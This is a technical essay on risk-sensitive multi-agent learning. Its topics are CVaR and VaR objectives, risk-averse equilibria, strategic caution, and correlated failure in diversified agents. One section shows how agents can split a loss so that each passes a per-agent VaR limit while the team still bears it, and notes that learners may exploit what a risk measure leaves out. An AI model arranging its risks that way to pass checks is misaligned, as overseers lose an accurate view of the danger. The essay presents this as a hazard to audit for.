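A team can also follow the best plan by changing the tail level partway through the run. A should use a level of 100%, which is the plain average, if B has had a loss, and about 1% if B lost nothing. RMIX also adjusts its tail levels during a run, but in the one battle that Qiu and colleagues analyse in detail, it did nearly the reverse. The level fell when an agent was hurt and alone, and rose to 100% when the team was about to win. That may be good tactics, but it is not how to minimise the CVaR of the team's total loss.

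Al Maruf and colleagues' method updates the tail level at each step. Its formula is exact for a plan fixed in advance, but they also use it to search for the best plan and state that the result is optimal. Luo and Delage, citing Hau and colleagues, say that total-return CVaR does not split into separate steps this way when an algorithm is improving the plan. The formula lets later choices depend on the tail levels, but the correct tail levels depend on those choices. The 40 agents may therefore agree on a value that no actual plan achieves.

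### What a separate agent has to know

To follow the best plan, A must know whether B lost 20. In the reserve formula for CVaR, only losses beyond a fixed reserve count, so A's best action depends on how much of the reserve is left. The best reserve in this example is 1. If B has lost 20, the reserve is gone and any further loss counts in full, so A should choose the action with the lower average loss. If B has lost nothing, A should wait, because waiting uses up exactly the reserve, while working risks a loss of 9 beyond it.

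For a single agent, the usual solution is to include its total reward so far in the information it acts on. In a team, that total includes rewards and losses that arose elsewhere, which a RiskQ agent may not be able to infer from its own history.

If A can't tell whether B has lost, it must do the same thing in both cases. Its best choice is then to wait, which gives a team CVaR of 17.00, 0.48 more than the best plan. The gap would be larger if waiting caused a loss of 3 instead of 1. An uninformed A would then do best to work every time, for a team CVaR of 18.32, while an informed A could achieve 16.92.

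The team's accumulated loss is a single number, so sending it takes much less capacity than sending full observations. A scheduler like MASK's or a shared memory like the microgrids' could carry it if the agents can measure their losses as they occur. Without such a channel, a designer can have each agent consider only future losses, as in RiskQ, but the team may then miss the plan with the lowest CVaR for the whole run.

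## What happens when each agent follows its own risk measure?

The methods described so far train agents to serve one shared objective. Agents with different owners, such as delivery robots from competing firms, have separate losses, and each may minimise its own risk. The group's outcome then depends on what each agent expects the others to do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can lower its average loss by changing only its own strategy. A risk-averse equilibrium replaces average loss with each agent's own risk measure, so no agent can lower its risk by changing only its own strategy. The agents may use different measures or different tail levels.

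When each agent follows its own risk measure, a game may have no equilibrium, because an agent can be averse to the randomness in its own strategy. Suppose one action loses 8 for certain and another loses 10 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 8 at the 5% level, but tossing a coin between them gives a CVaR of 8.8. An agent that dislikes its own randomness would refuse to toss the coin, and some games have no equilibrium unless the agents randomise. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a risk-averse equilibrium may not exist for this reason. It proves that one always exists if each agent averages over its own random choices and is risk-averse only about the other agents' choices. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games*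 (2020) proves that an equilibrium exists under CVaR if an agent may randomise freely among actions that each have the best CVaR.

### A dam that needs two contributors

Two agents live beside a river. A flood has a 30% probability and costs each of them 10. A dam stops the flood, but only if both agents contribute, at a cost of 1 each. They decide at the same time, and agent A thinks B will contribute with probability p, whether or not a flood is coming.

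If A doesn't contribute, there is no dam, and A loses 10 in 30% of runs. Its average loss is 3, and its CVaR is 10 at any tail level up to 30%.

If A contributes, it pays 1 in every run. It loses another 10 if B fails to contribute and the flood comes, which has probability 0.3 × (1 − p). A's average loss is 1 + 3 × (1 − p), which is below 3 if p is more than one third. For tail levels α up to 30%, A's CVaR is

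1 + 10 × 0.3 × (1 − p) / α,

as long as the extra loss has a probability of at most α. Otherwise the CVaR is 11, and A does better not to contribute. Setting the formula below 10 gives p > 1 − 3α. A therefore needs p to be above 40% at the 20% level and above 85% at the 5% level.

| A's tail level | A contributes if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% |
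| 5% | 85% |
| 1% | 97% |

A little caution makes A more willing to contribute, because A gives the flood more weight. At the 30% level, the worst outcomes of doing nothing are already all floods, so more caution can't make doing nothing look worse. More caution does make contributing look worse, because A concentrates on the runs in which it pays for a dam that is never finished.

Suppose each agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner will contribute. If both agents minimise CVaR at the 20% level, both contribute and each loses 1. If both minimise CVaR at the 5% level, both decline and each loses 10 in 30% of runs. Although each of these agents has minimised its own CVaR given its expectations, the team's CVaR at the 5% level is 20, because the floods hit both agents at once. If both had contributed, each would have lost only 1 and the team's CVaR would have been 2.

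At every tail level in the table, there is one equilibrium in which the dam gets built and another in which it doesn't. A should contribute if B is certain to, but would waste its money if B is certain not to. Caution changes how confident the agents must be to reach the better equilibrium. In other games, it can also change which equilibria exist. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) describes a coordination game in which risk aversion removes every equilibrium where the players don't randomise.

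A planner choosing for both agents would build the dam at any tail level. But giving the agents a shared loss barely helps if they still decide separately. At the 5% level, contributing lowers the team's CVaR only if p is above 83%, almost the same threshold as before. A holds back mostly because it doubts B will contribute, and only slightly because it is indifferent to B's losses.

### Doubt about the flood and doubt about the partner

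A faces risk from the environment, such as a flood, and strategic risk, which comes from not knowing what B will do. DRIMA, described earlier, has a separate setting for each risk, as does the algorithm in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

In the dam example, the two kinds of caution push A in opposite directions. If A is cautious only about the flood, it computes its CVaR for each choice B could make, then averages over those choices. If A is cautious only about B, it averages over the flood first, then applies CVaR over B's choices.

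| What A is cautious about | Threshold for p at the 20% level | At the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% |
| The flood only | 10% | 10% |
| B's choice only | 87% | 97% |
| The flood, then B's choice | 82% | 95.5% |
| A's total loss | 40% | 85% |

Caution about the flood alone would get the dam built more easily, but caution about B prevents it. The second kind of caution is called strategic risk aversion, and several recent papers recommend it for training agents to cooperate.

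### Why strategic risk aversion can help

Suppose now that one contribution is enough to build the dam. A can contribute and lose 1 for certain, or rely on B and lose 10 if B does nothing and the flood comes. If A minimises its average loss, it contributes when p is below 67%. At the 5% level, it contributes when p is below 98%. Doubt about B now makes A contribute, and the worst that can happen as a result is that both agents contribute when one would have been enough.

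In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study strategic risk aversion in games where agents share a reward but each agent's effort reduces its own payoff. Such agents may free-ride, leaving the work to a partner. Qu and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric two-player games, enough strategic risk aversion rules out any equilibrium with more than a chosen amount of free-riding. This is because an agent that does nothing could lose a lot if its partner stops working too.

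In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target 1 unit away. The shared penalty is half the squared distance by which they miss, and each robot also pays half the square of its own effort. Their average effort at equilibrium is

1 / (3 − τε/2),

where τ measures strategic risk aversion and ε measures how randomly the robots act. With τ = 0, each pushes with an effort of 0.33, which is too little, because neither counts the benefit to the other. The best effort for both is 0.4, and they reach it when τε = 1. As τε approaches 2, each robot's effort approaches 0.5, and both end up worse off than with no risk aversion. So moderate caution corrects one mistake, and too much introduces another.

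Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO) trains each agent with an imaginary adversary in place of its partner. The adversary learns to lower the agent's return but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. This penalty limits the harm the adversary can do, while still letting it be unhelpful in plausible ways. The penalty is 1/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger τ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious.

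Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with independent PPO (IPPO), a common method that trains each agent on its own return. They then paired agents from separate training runs.

- In a small kitchen game, two agents carried onions to a pot and paid for each movement. In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and let the other work. SRPO agents shared the work, earned more, and kept their performance with new partners.
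- In a game of tag, two chasers pursued a runner. SRPO gave up a little performance in training but did better with new partners and a new runner.
- In a simulated warehouse, the agents trained in teams of four. IPPO's deliveries dropped quickly as the number of robots grew, because they collided more often. SRPO delivered more with ten robots.

The researchers also trained small Qwen language models to debate school mathematics problems over three rounds. In all six pairings of different-sized models, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%. When the partner was an untrained Llama model, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. SRPO models were harder to mislead and better at persuading a mistaken partner of the right answer. However, each setting had only one training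 run, so the reported error margins don't include variation between runs.

This is good evidence that strategic risk aversion helps agents work with strangers. It is weaker evidence about tasks like the first dam, because one agent can carry an onion, deliver a shelf or solve a mathematics problem even if its partner is useless. The closest test to the dam is Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. SRPO's scores there also fell with new partners, though less than IPPO's. Qu and colleagues set τ to 0.01 in Hanabi and to 10 or 20 in the other tasks. Different reward scales make these values hard to compare, but the Hanabi result doesn't show what strong caution does when every player is needed.

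### The price of a safe choice

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests a stag hunt, a game much closer to the dam. Two hunters each get 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter gets 2 for hunting a hare, whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag has the higher average return if the partner hunts it with probability above 50%, but it has the higher CVaR at the 5% level only if that probability is above 97.5%.

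The experiment put this choice on a 9-by-9 grid where agents gathered resources and met repeatedly. The less cautious teams learned to hunt the stag and earned a team return of about 60. The most cautious settled for hares and earned about 20. (In these experiments a smaller τ means more caution, the reverse of the paper's own definitions.)

When their partner sometimes ignored its training and repeated one fixed action, the cautious agents kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these losses are relative to each team's own starting return. A team that starts at 60 can lose almost two thirds of its return and still do better than a team that stays at 20.

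The paper's results on Overcooked, a longer cooking game, are more favourable to caution. All the risk-averse versions did about as well with their usual partners as the version without risk aversion. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the less cautious versions and those without risk aversion kept less than 40%. When paired with unfamiliar partners trained to play a Nash equilibrium, moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as those partners. This doesn't show that the pair as a whole did well.

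### What agents can compute and learn

The dam example involves only one decision, but in a Markov game the agents make a series of decisions, and their joint actions affect both their rewards and the next state of the world. In a risk-sensitive Markov game, each agent applies a risk measure at every step, usually to the other agents' actions, the next state or both. Caution therefore compounds over many steps, as it does with the step-by-step CVaR in the previous section.

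*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that even approximating a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games if strategies depend only on the current state. Games with a fully shared reward are easier, so this difficulty matters most when agents have their own objectives.

Mazumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents are risk-averse and choose imperfectly, taking better actions more often but not always. The resulting equilibrium is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). If the agents are risk-averse enough and their choices are random enough, ordinary learning algorithms can find an RQE in any game with a finite number of actions and steps, whatever the payoffs. Some of the levels of risk aversion and randomness that meet this condition also reproduce how people played 13 games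 in laboratory experiments.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extended the approach to two-player games with no final step. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, then weakened the conditions. For one common choice of penalties, a single-decision game has exactly one RQE if

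16 × ε₁ × ε₂ × τ₁ × τ₂ > 1,

where the εs measure the two agents' randomness and the τs their strategic risk aversion. The payoffs don't appear in the condition. In longer games, the proof for these penalties also requires agents to discount future rewards heavily enough. The algorithm adjusts the agents' strategies faster than its estimates of their value, the opposite of usual practice.

A unique equilibrium is easier to learn, but it may be a bad one. In the dam example that needs both agents, suppose ε is 0.2 and τ is 2 for each, and we average over the flood so that each agent is risk-averse only about what its partner does. The left side of the condition is 2.56, so there is only one equilibrium. In it, each agent contributes 19% of the time and the dam is built in about 4% of runs. The average loss is 3.1 per agent, slightly worse than if neither ever contributed. If we keep the randomness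 but remove the risk aversion, each agent contributes about 90% of the time, and the average loss falls to 1.5.

In Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments, risk aversion made training more consistent. Two risk-averse chasers in a tag game earned an average of 36.7 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Chasers trained with MAPPO, a standard method, earned 35.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9. Some experiments used less risk aversion than the theorem requires, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

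An algorithm that looks for a Nash equilibrium can switch abruptly between two equilibria when its payoff estimates change slightly. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that the corresponding RQE changes only in proportion to the error in those estimates. The paper also bounds regret, which is how much an agent could gain by changing its own strategy. Over K runs, total regret grows roughly with √K, plus a fixed amount per run for errors in estimating risk and finding the equilibrium. Neither result measures how the chosen equilibrium compares with one that would be better for everyone.

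### When caution helps and when it harms

The usefulness of strategic caution depends first on whether one agent's effort can replace another's. Doubt about the others is a reason to act when a single contribution protects everyone, but a reason to hold back when every agent must contribute. In the second case, the problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose ten agents must all contribute to the dam and each decides independently. An agent minimising its average loss will contribute only if each of the other nine does so with probability above 88.5%. At the 5% level, the threshold is 98.2%.

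The outcome also depends on how safe an agent is if it doesn't help build the dam. Suppose each agent in the two-agent example can move away from the river, but loses 2 by doing so. An agent at the 5% level will then contribute only if p is above 98%, so cooperation becomes even less likely. But failing to cooperate does less damage, since each agent loses 2 instead of 1 and avoids the loss of 10 it would risk by staying near the river without a dam.

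Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues observed this kind of withdrawal in *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024). In their experiment, each of four agents could tie its rewards to its neighbours' actions or keep to itself. Agents that gave losses more weight kept to themselves more often. The rewards for getting involved came from a range centred on zero, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much agents lose by withdrawing when working together is valuable. The proof that the agents' learning settles on an equilibrium also relies on assumptions that Ghaemi and colleagues call hard to verify.

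Finally, agents need to predict each other well. A needs to be 85% sure that B will contribute at the 5% level and 97% sure at the 1% level, so if B keeps 90% of its promises, a promise from B is enough at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-averse Players* (2016) assumes that every player knows every other player's attitude to risk, but knowing how sure the other agent needs to be doesn't give either agent a reason to be sure of the other. If B can see that A has already contributed, B will contribute at any tail level, and if A can count on that, A can safely go first.

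## Can every agent stay within its risk limit while the team does not?

A team can exceed its risk limit while every member stays within its own, simply because the team has many members. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any run. If they act independently, the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, so 63% of runs contain at least one disaster. At the 1% level, each agent's VaR is 0 because its chance of a disaster is below 1%, but the team's VaR is four disasters.

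The average is one disaster per run, no matter how the agents' failures are related. If the agents always fail together, only 0.1% of runs have any disasters, but each of those has 1,000. If no two agents ever fail in the same run, every run has exactly one.

A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any disaster can limit each of 1,000 agents to 0.001%. This works however the agents' failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Showing with 95% confidence that one agent meets its limit takes about 300,000 runs without a disaster. Showing that the team meets its 1% limit takes about 300 team runs without one. If the agents are identical, both tests involve the same number of agent runs, but only the team test includes the agents' effects on one another.

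### One loss in ten slices

A team can also divide a single large risk so that no member appears to carry any of it. Suppose ten agents must each have a VaR of 0 at the 1% level, and the team faces a loss of 100 with probability 9%. The team can split the cases where the loss occurs into ten separate groups, each with probability 0.9%, and assign the whole loss in each group to a different agent. Each agent then loses 100 in only 0.9% of runs, so its VaR is 0, but the team still loses 100 in 9% of runs.

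| How the agents divide the loss | Sum of individual VaRs | Sum of individual CVaRs | Team VaR | Team CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent bears all of it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each bears 10 every time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each bears 100 in its own slice | 0 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

An agent's CVaR in the last row is (0.9% × 100 + 0.1% × 0) / 1% = 90. A CVaR limit of 10 per agent would therefore expose the hidden loss by ruling out the slices, while still allowing the equal shares. But the agents' CVaRs sum to 900, nine times the team's actual CVaR, because these agents never have their worst runs together.

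### Tail levels add up

For any losses L₁ to Lₙ and tail levels α₁ to αₙ, the VaR guarantee of Embrechts, Liu and Wang mentioned earlier is

The VaR of the team's total loss, L₁ + … + Lₙ, at level α₁ + … + αₙ is at most the sum of the agents' individual VaRs, where the VaR of agent i's loss Lᵢ is taken at level αᵢ.

Agent i's loss exceeds its VaR in at most a share αᵢ of runs, so at least one agent's loss exceeds its VaR in at most α₁ + … + αₙ of them. In all other runs, the team loses no more than the sum of the VaRs. Ten limits at the 1% level therefore guarantee only that the team's loss exceeds this sum in at most 10% of runs. The sliced team's 9% chance of a loss is consistent with this bound.

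Embrechts and colleagues also prove that if the agents can divide the loss freely and the tail levels add up to less than 100%, some division reaches the bound. For losses that are never negative, one such division has the first agent bear the whole loss in the worst α₁ of outcomes, the second bear it in the next α₂, and so on, with the last agent bearing it in all remaining outcomes.

Suppose the team's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each of ten agents has a limit on its VaR at the 1% level. The first agent bears the whole loss when it is above 99, the second when it is between 98 and 99, and so on to the ninth, when it is between 91 and 92. Each of these nine has a VaR of 0. The tenth bears the whole loss when it is 91 or less and has a VaR of 90, which is also the team's VaR at the 10% level. The team's VaR at the 1% level is 99.

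Other divisions can do equally well. Wang and Wei (2020) describe all of them in *Characterizing Optimal Allocations in Quantile-based Risk Sharing* and find that mutually exclusive losses, where one agent's loss rules out another's, are central. Agents that minimise CVaR can instead share every loss in fixed proportions.

If the tail levels add up to 100%, agents can even report gains that the team doesn't have. Suppose 100 agents have limits at the 1% level and no loss to share. In each run, one agent chosen at random pays 1 to each of the other 99. Every agent gains 1 in 99% of runs and loses 99 in the rest, so its VaR at the 1% level is −1, which counts as a gain. The VaRs sum to −100 although the team gains nothing, and raising the stakes lowers the sum without limit. Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2024), in *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures*, compare such allocations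 to agents gambling against each other.

With CVaR, the guarantee holds at the largest of the agents' tail levels instead of at their sum. This advantage depends on counting the worst outcomes. Embrechts and colleagues' theorem also covers Range Value at Risk, which leaves out a share of the worst outcomes and averages the next ones. The shares left out add up across agents, just as VaR levels do. So if engineers discard each agent's worst 1% of runs as outliers and compute CVaR from the rest, a team of ten agents can again have a loss in 9% of runs that no agent's CVaR includes.

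### Small errors in the model

Dividing a loss this finely requires an accurate model of it. In the example with losses from 0 to 100, suppose the agents fix their boundaries at 99, 98 and so on, but every loss turns out 0.01% larger than they assumed. The first agent then bears a loss in slightly more than 1% of runs, so its VaR jumps from 0 to 99 and the sum of the VaRs rises from 90 to 189. If the agents had split every loss equally and used CVaR, the sum would have risen only from 99.50 to 99.51.

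For losses that vary smoothly, Embrechts and colleagues prove that every division with the lowest total risk is fragile in this way if even one agent uses VaR, but that at least one such division is not fragile if all the agents use CVaR.

The ten slices of 0.9% leave some room for error. If the chance of the loss is really 9.5%, each slice grows to 0.95% and every agent still passes. At 10.1%, every agent's VaR jumps to 100, and the sum jumps from 0 to 1,000. An auditor can look for hidden slices by raising the assumed failure rates slightly and checking whether the reported VaRs jump.

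### A market in which nobody pays for protection

A planner, such as a holding company that spreads losses over its subsidiaries, could make the divisions described so far. Embrechts and colleagues show that self-interested agents can reach the same result through trade. In their model, each agent can pay others to take over its losses and tries to minimise its own risk measure plus what it pays. Each agent may take on between zero and the team's total loss.

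If every agent uses VaR and the chance of a loss is no greater than the sum of their tail levels, there is an equilibrium in which the price of protection is zero. The ten-agent team meets this condition, because its chance of a loss is 9% and its tail levels sum to 10%. Each agent holds a slice of the loss with a VaR of zero, so none will pay to get rid of it. If the agents minimised CVaR at the 10% level instead, the equilibrium price of passing on the whole loss would be 90.

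Real firms care about more than their regulatory limits, so Embrechts and colleagues also consider agents that minimise their average loss plus a cost for their measured risk. The ten VaR agents would then pay at most 9, the average loss, to pass on the whole loss. An insurer has to charge more than that to cover its own costs and the capital it holds against bad years, so these agents would turn it down.

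### Would learning agents find such a division?

The way a team assigns work can create slices without any agent looking for them. Suppose each run consists of one job, 9% of jobs end in a loss of 100, and a dispatcher sends each job to one of ten identical agents at random. Each agent loses 100 in 0.9% of all runs, so its VaR at the 1% level is 0. But it loses 100 in 9% of the jobs it handles, so its VaR over those jobs is 100. Whether the agents pass therefore depends on whether the tester counts all runs or only those each agent handles.

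It is less certain whether agents would learn to divide a loss this way. The theorems establish which divisions are best and that trade can sustain them, but they assume that the agents know the distribution of the loss and can transfer any part of it. They also don't show how a learning algorithm would find one of these divisions.

The closest evidence comes from a single learner. The seller of a call option owes money if a share ends above a set price, and can offset this risk by trading the share. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to do this trading on 400,000 simulated price paths. They trained each network to minimise CVaR at a different tail level and compared its trades with a standard hedge.

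At tail levels of 50% and above, the networks mostly speculated instead of hedging. Their positions had a rank correlation of about −0.27 with the standard hedge. They earned about 1.37 more on average, on an option that sold for 3.16, but risked extreme losses. At tail levels of 15% and below, the correlation was at least 0.94 and the speculation disappeared. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also found no speculation in networks trained at the 5% level.

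So a learner can exploit what its risk measure leaves out without being told to, and a stricter measure can prevent this. But these experiments involved one learner and CVaR, so it remains a conjecture that a team trained on VaR would slice its losses. It may not learn to, because VaR can stay the same while an agent's losses become rarer. An agent that loses 100 in 9% of runs has a VaR of 100, and its VaR is still 100 after it cuts that rate to 2%. A learner that improves in small steps would see no change in VaR until the rate reaches 1%. Losses that vary smoothly would give it more guidance. People could also produce slices unintentionally by reassigning tasks until every agent passed its test.

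Agents that want tail risk are harder to restrain, even with CVaR limits. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) studies traders who care little about extreme losses, for example because someone else would bear them. It proves that in many standard market models, neither VaR nor CVaR limits reduce the expected utility these traders can achieve.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the problem to the rule that doubling a loss doubles its risk. A position that gains 1 unit in 99.99% of runs and loses 99 units in the other 0.01% has a CVaR of 0 at the 1% level, because the gains within the worst 1% of runs exactly offset the loss. Doubling a CVaR of 0 still gives 0, so a trader can make the position a thousand times larger and stay within any limit. If ten agents each hold the original position and lose in the same runs, the team loses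 990 units in those runs, but its CVaR is still 0.

According to *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020), limits can restrain these traders if they apply throughout the trading period instead of only once, and if they are strict enough given the reward the market offers for taking risk.

### Adding up limits across AI systems

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recommend that institutions set separate risk limits for each AI agent and for the whole fleet, because an attack coordinated across many agents can push the fleet over its limit while every agent stays within its own. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names.

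One of their examples shows that a limit for a single agent can hide a large risk. A catastrophe that costs at least $50,000 has a probability of about 0.59%. By itself, it has a VaR of 0 at the 1% level, but its CVaR is at least about $29,700, far above the limit of $2,500. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real system.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on one model fail almost in unison, so they would set the fleet's charge at the sum of the individual CVaRs. That rule would charge the sliced team 900 when its CVaR is 100, so it would be better to base the charge on a record of the fleet's total losses.

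A fleet limit also can't cover losses that arise between organisations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI agents from an insurer's point of view, treats dealings between different firms' agents as a separate source of accumulated losses.

The same problem arises between AI developers, some of which judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found this idea in the safety frameworks of at least six companies as of October 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed each company to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor's similarly capable model had weaker ones. OpenAI's required that this not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues warn that each company may correctly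 judge its own addition to be small while the total grows unnoticed.

A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an invented example in which the developers' marginal risks add up to far less than the total risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a dangerously capable AI, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is (1 − 0.2³) × 90% = 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.9 percentage points, and the three reports add up to less than 9 points. Adding the risks that each would pose alone overstates the total, because three times 72% is 216%.

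Adding up limits also requires the limits to be numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no provider stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI came closer than most by naming a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but without a probability, that figure can't be added to another company's.

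*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If that total were a 1% chance per year of some disaster, limiting each of ten developers to 0.1% would keep the combined risk within 1%, however their failures were related. Someone would have to set the total and divide it among the developers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in US aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

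## When does individual prudence make agents fail together?

A VaR limit can let agents hide a loss that they still bear. Agents that actually reduce their own risks can also put the team in more danger, because they all do it in the same way. Before anything goes wrong, they may spread their risks over the same assets, so that a single large loss reaches everyone. After a loss, they may all take the same protective step, such as selling, and each agent's step adds to the others' losses.

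### Two agents that hedge alike

Two assets have independent losses. In any run, each asset loses 1 with probability 8%, 3 with probability 2%, and otherwise nothing. Two agents each hold one unit in total, and an agent fails if it loses 1 or more.

If each agent holds a different asset, it fails with probability 10%, and both fail with probability 10% × 10% = 1%.

If both agents split their holdings evenly, each bears half of the assets' combined loss and fails when that combined loss is at least 2. This happens if either asset loses 3 (probability 3.96%) or if both lose 1 (0.64%), so each agent's chance of failure drops to 4.6%. But the agents now have identical holdings and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

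| | Each holds one asset | Both split evenly | One holds 80/20, the other 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails | 10% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CVaR of an agent's own loss, at 5% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| CVaR of the agents' total loss, at 5% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

An agent that minimises its own CVaR will split evenly, because no other division gives it a CVaR below 1.4. The last row stays the same because the two agents together hold one unit of each asset in every column. Splitting changes only which agent bears a loss and whether the loss makes that agent fail, so the CVaR of summed losses can't reflect the danger of the agents failing together.

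An objective that counts failures can account for agents failing together. Suppose, as before, that k failures cause a team loss of k^s. The average loss is 0.18 + 0.01 × 2^s if each agent holds one asset and 0.046 × 2^s if both split evenly. Splitting is worse on average when 2^s is above 5 (s above about 2.3), so a double failure has to cause more than five times the loss of a single one. Even a team whose loss is the square of the number of failures would do better on average by splitting. But a team that minimises the CVaR of the number of failures at the 5% level would avoid splitting even when s is 1, because splitting raises that CVaR from 1.2 to 1.84.

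The allocation in the last column of the table does better than either extreme. Each agent keeps 80% in its own asset and puts 20% in the other's, so a loss of 3 on one asset costs the other agent only 0.6. An agent then fails if its main asset loses 3, or if its main asset loses 1 and the other asset loses anything, which has a total probability of 2.8%. Both agents fail only if both assets lose value. This allocation beats the even split whenever a double failure is worse than a single one.

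Separate agents may not find this arrangement. An agent that minimises its own CVaR prefers the even split. One that minimises its own chance of failure prefers an 80/20 split but has no reason to favour either asset. If both agents favour the same asset, they fail in the same runs, 2.8% of the total.

### Which losses make splitting dangerous?

The example depends on the rare losses of 3. The next table keeps each asset's chance of a loss at 10% and changes only the size of that loss.

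| Possible losses on each asset | Both fail if each holds one asset | Both fail if they split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 with probability 8%, 3 with probability 2% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 3 with probability 10% | 1% | 19% |

In the first row, a loss on one asset never brings down an agent that has split. Splitting prevents the cases where one agent fails without adding any where both fail, so everyone gains. In the last row, a loss on either asset brings down both agents if they split. An agent that splits evenly then fails in 19% of runs instead of 10%, so an agent that wants to avoid its own failure already has a reason to specialise. In the middle row, individual and team interests conflict because splitting makes most losses harmless, but an occasional large loss brings down both agents.

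Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, reach a similar conclusion about financial firms. In their model, diversification that is best for each firm can be worse for society, depending critically on how the risks are distributed. Their case against sharing risk is strongest when extreme losses are fairly common and risks within an asset class are highly correlated. They also assume that the financial system recovers more slowly if many firms collapse at once. Under those conditions, society does best with less risk-sharing and fewer massive collapses. They derive the exact conditions under which restricting risk-sharing helps, so their result is not an argument against diversification in general.

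### What the banking models found

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) simulates banks that divide their money among assets with heavy-tailed losses, where extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the model, the cost of k simultaneous failures grows as k^s.

With two banks, each is least likely to fail if it spreads its money evenly across the assets, but a joint failure is least likely if the banks hold different assets. When s is 1, only the average number of failures matters, so the best choice for each bank is also best for the pair. As s rises, the best portfolios for the pair become less alike.

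Beale and colleagues also simulated five banks and looked for a simple way to predict the cost of multiple failures. Two measures together explained over 90% of the variation in the logarithm of that cost. One is the average distance between the banks' portfolios. The other is imbalance, which measures how unevenly the banks as a group spread their money over the assets. In the two-agent example, holdings of 80/20 and 20/80 are far apart and have no imbalance. If both agents hold 80/20, the distance is zero and the group is imbalanced towards the first asset.

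The 90% figure describes differences between simulated portfolios. Real banks also differ in size, in what they owe one another and in how quickly they can sell assets. Beale and colleagues limit their claim to model systems and say only that it hints at a way for regulators to encourage more varied diversification.

In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) proves that diversification can make systemic crises more likely even though it lowers each institution's chance of failure. If such crises cause extra costs, full diversification is no longer best, and the best degree may be arbitrarily low. In Wagner's model, the extra costs arise because banks that must sell their assets at the same time get less for them. The same analysis applies when banks insure one another or when countries connect their financial systems.

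Banks don't have to harm one another for the problem to appear. In Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi's *Inefficient Diversification* (2012), the cost falls on a customer with money in both banks. The customer gets c from a bank that survives and a smaller amount, a, from one that fails. If each bank fails with probability p and both fail with probability q, the customer's average satisfaction is

q × u(2a) + 2(p − q) × u(c + a) + (1 − 2p + q) × u(2c),

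where u(x) is how much the customer values receiving x. If u is a straight line, q cancels out and the customer wants only what the banks want, a low p. If the customer is risk-averse, losing the second deposit hurts more than losing the first, so q matters too. With the probabilities in the two-agent example, the customer is worse off when the banks split evenly if losing both deposits is more than five times as bad as losing one. A person who depends on two AI agents for the same kind of help is in much the same position.

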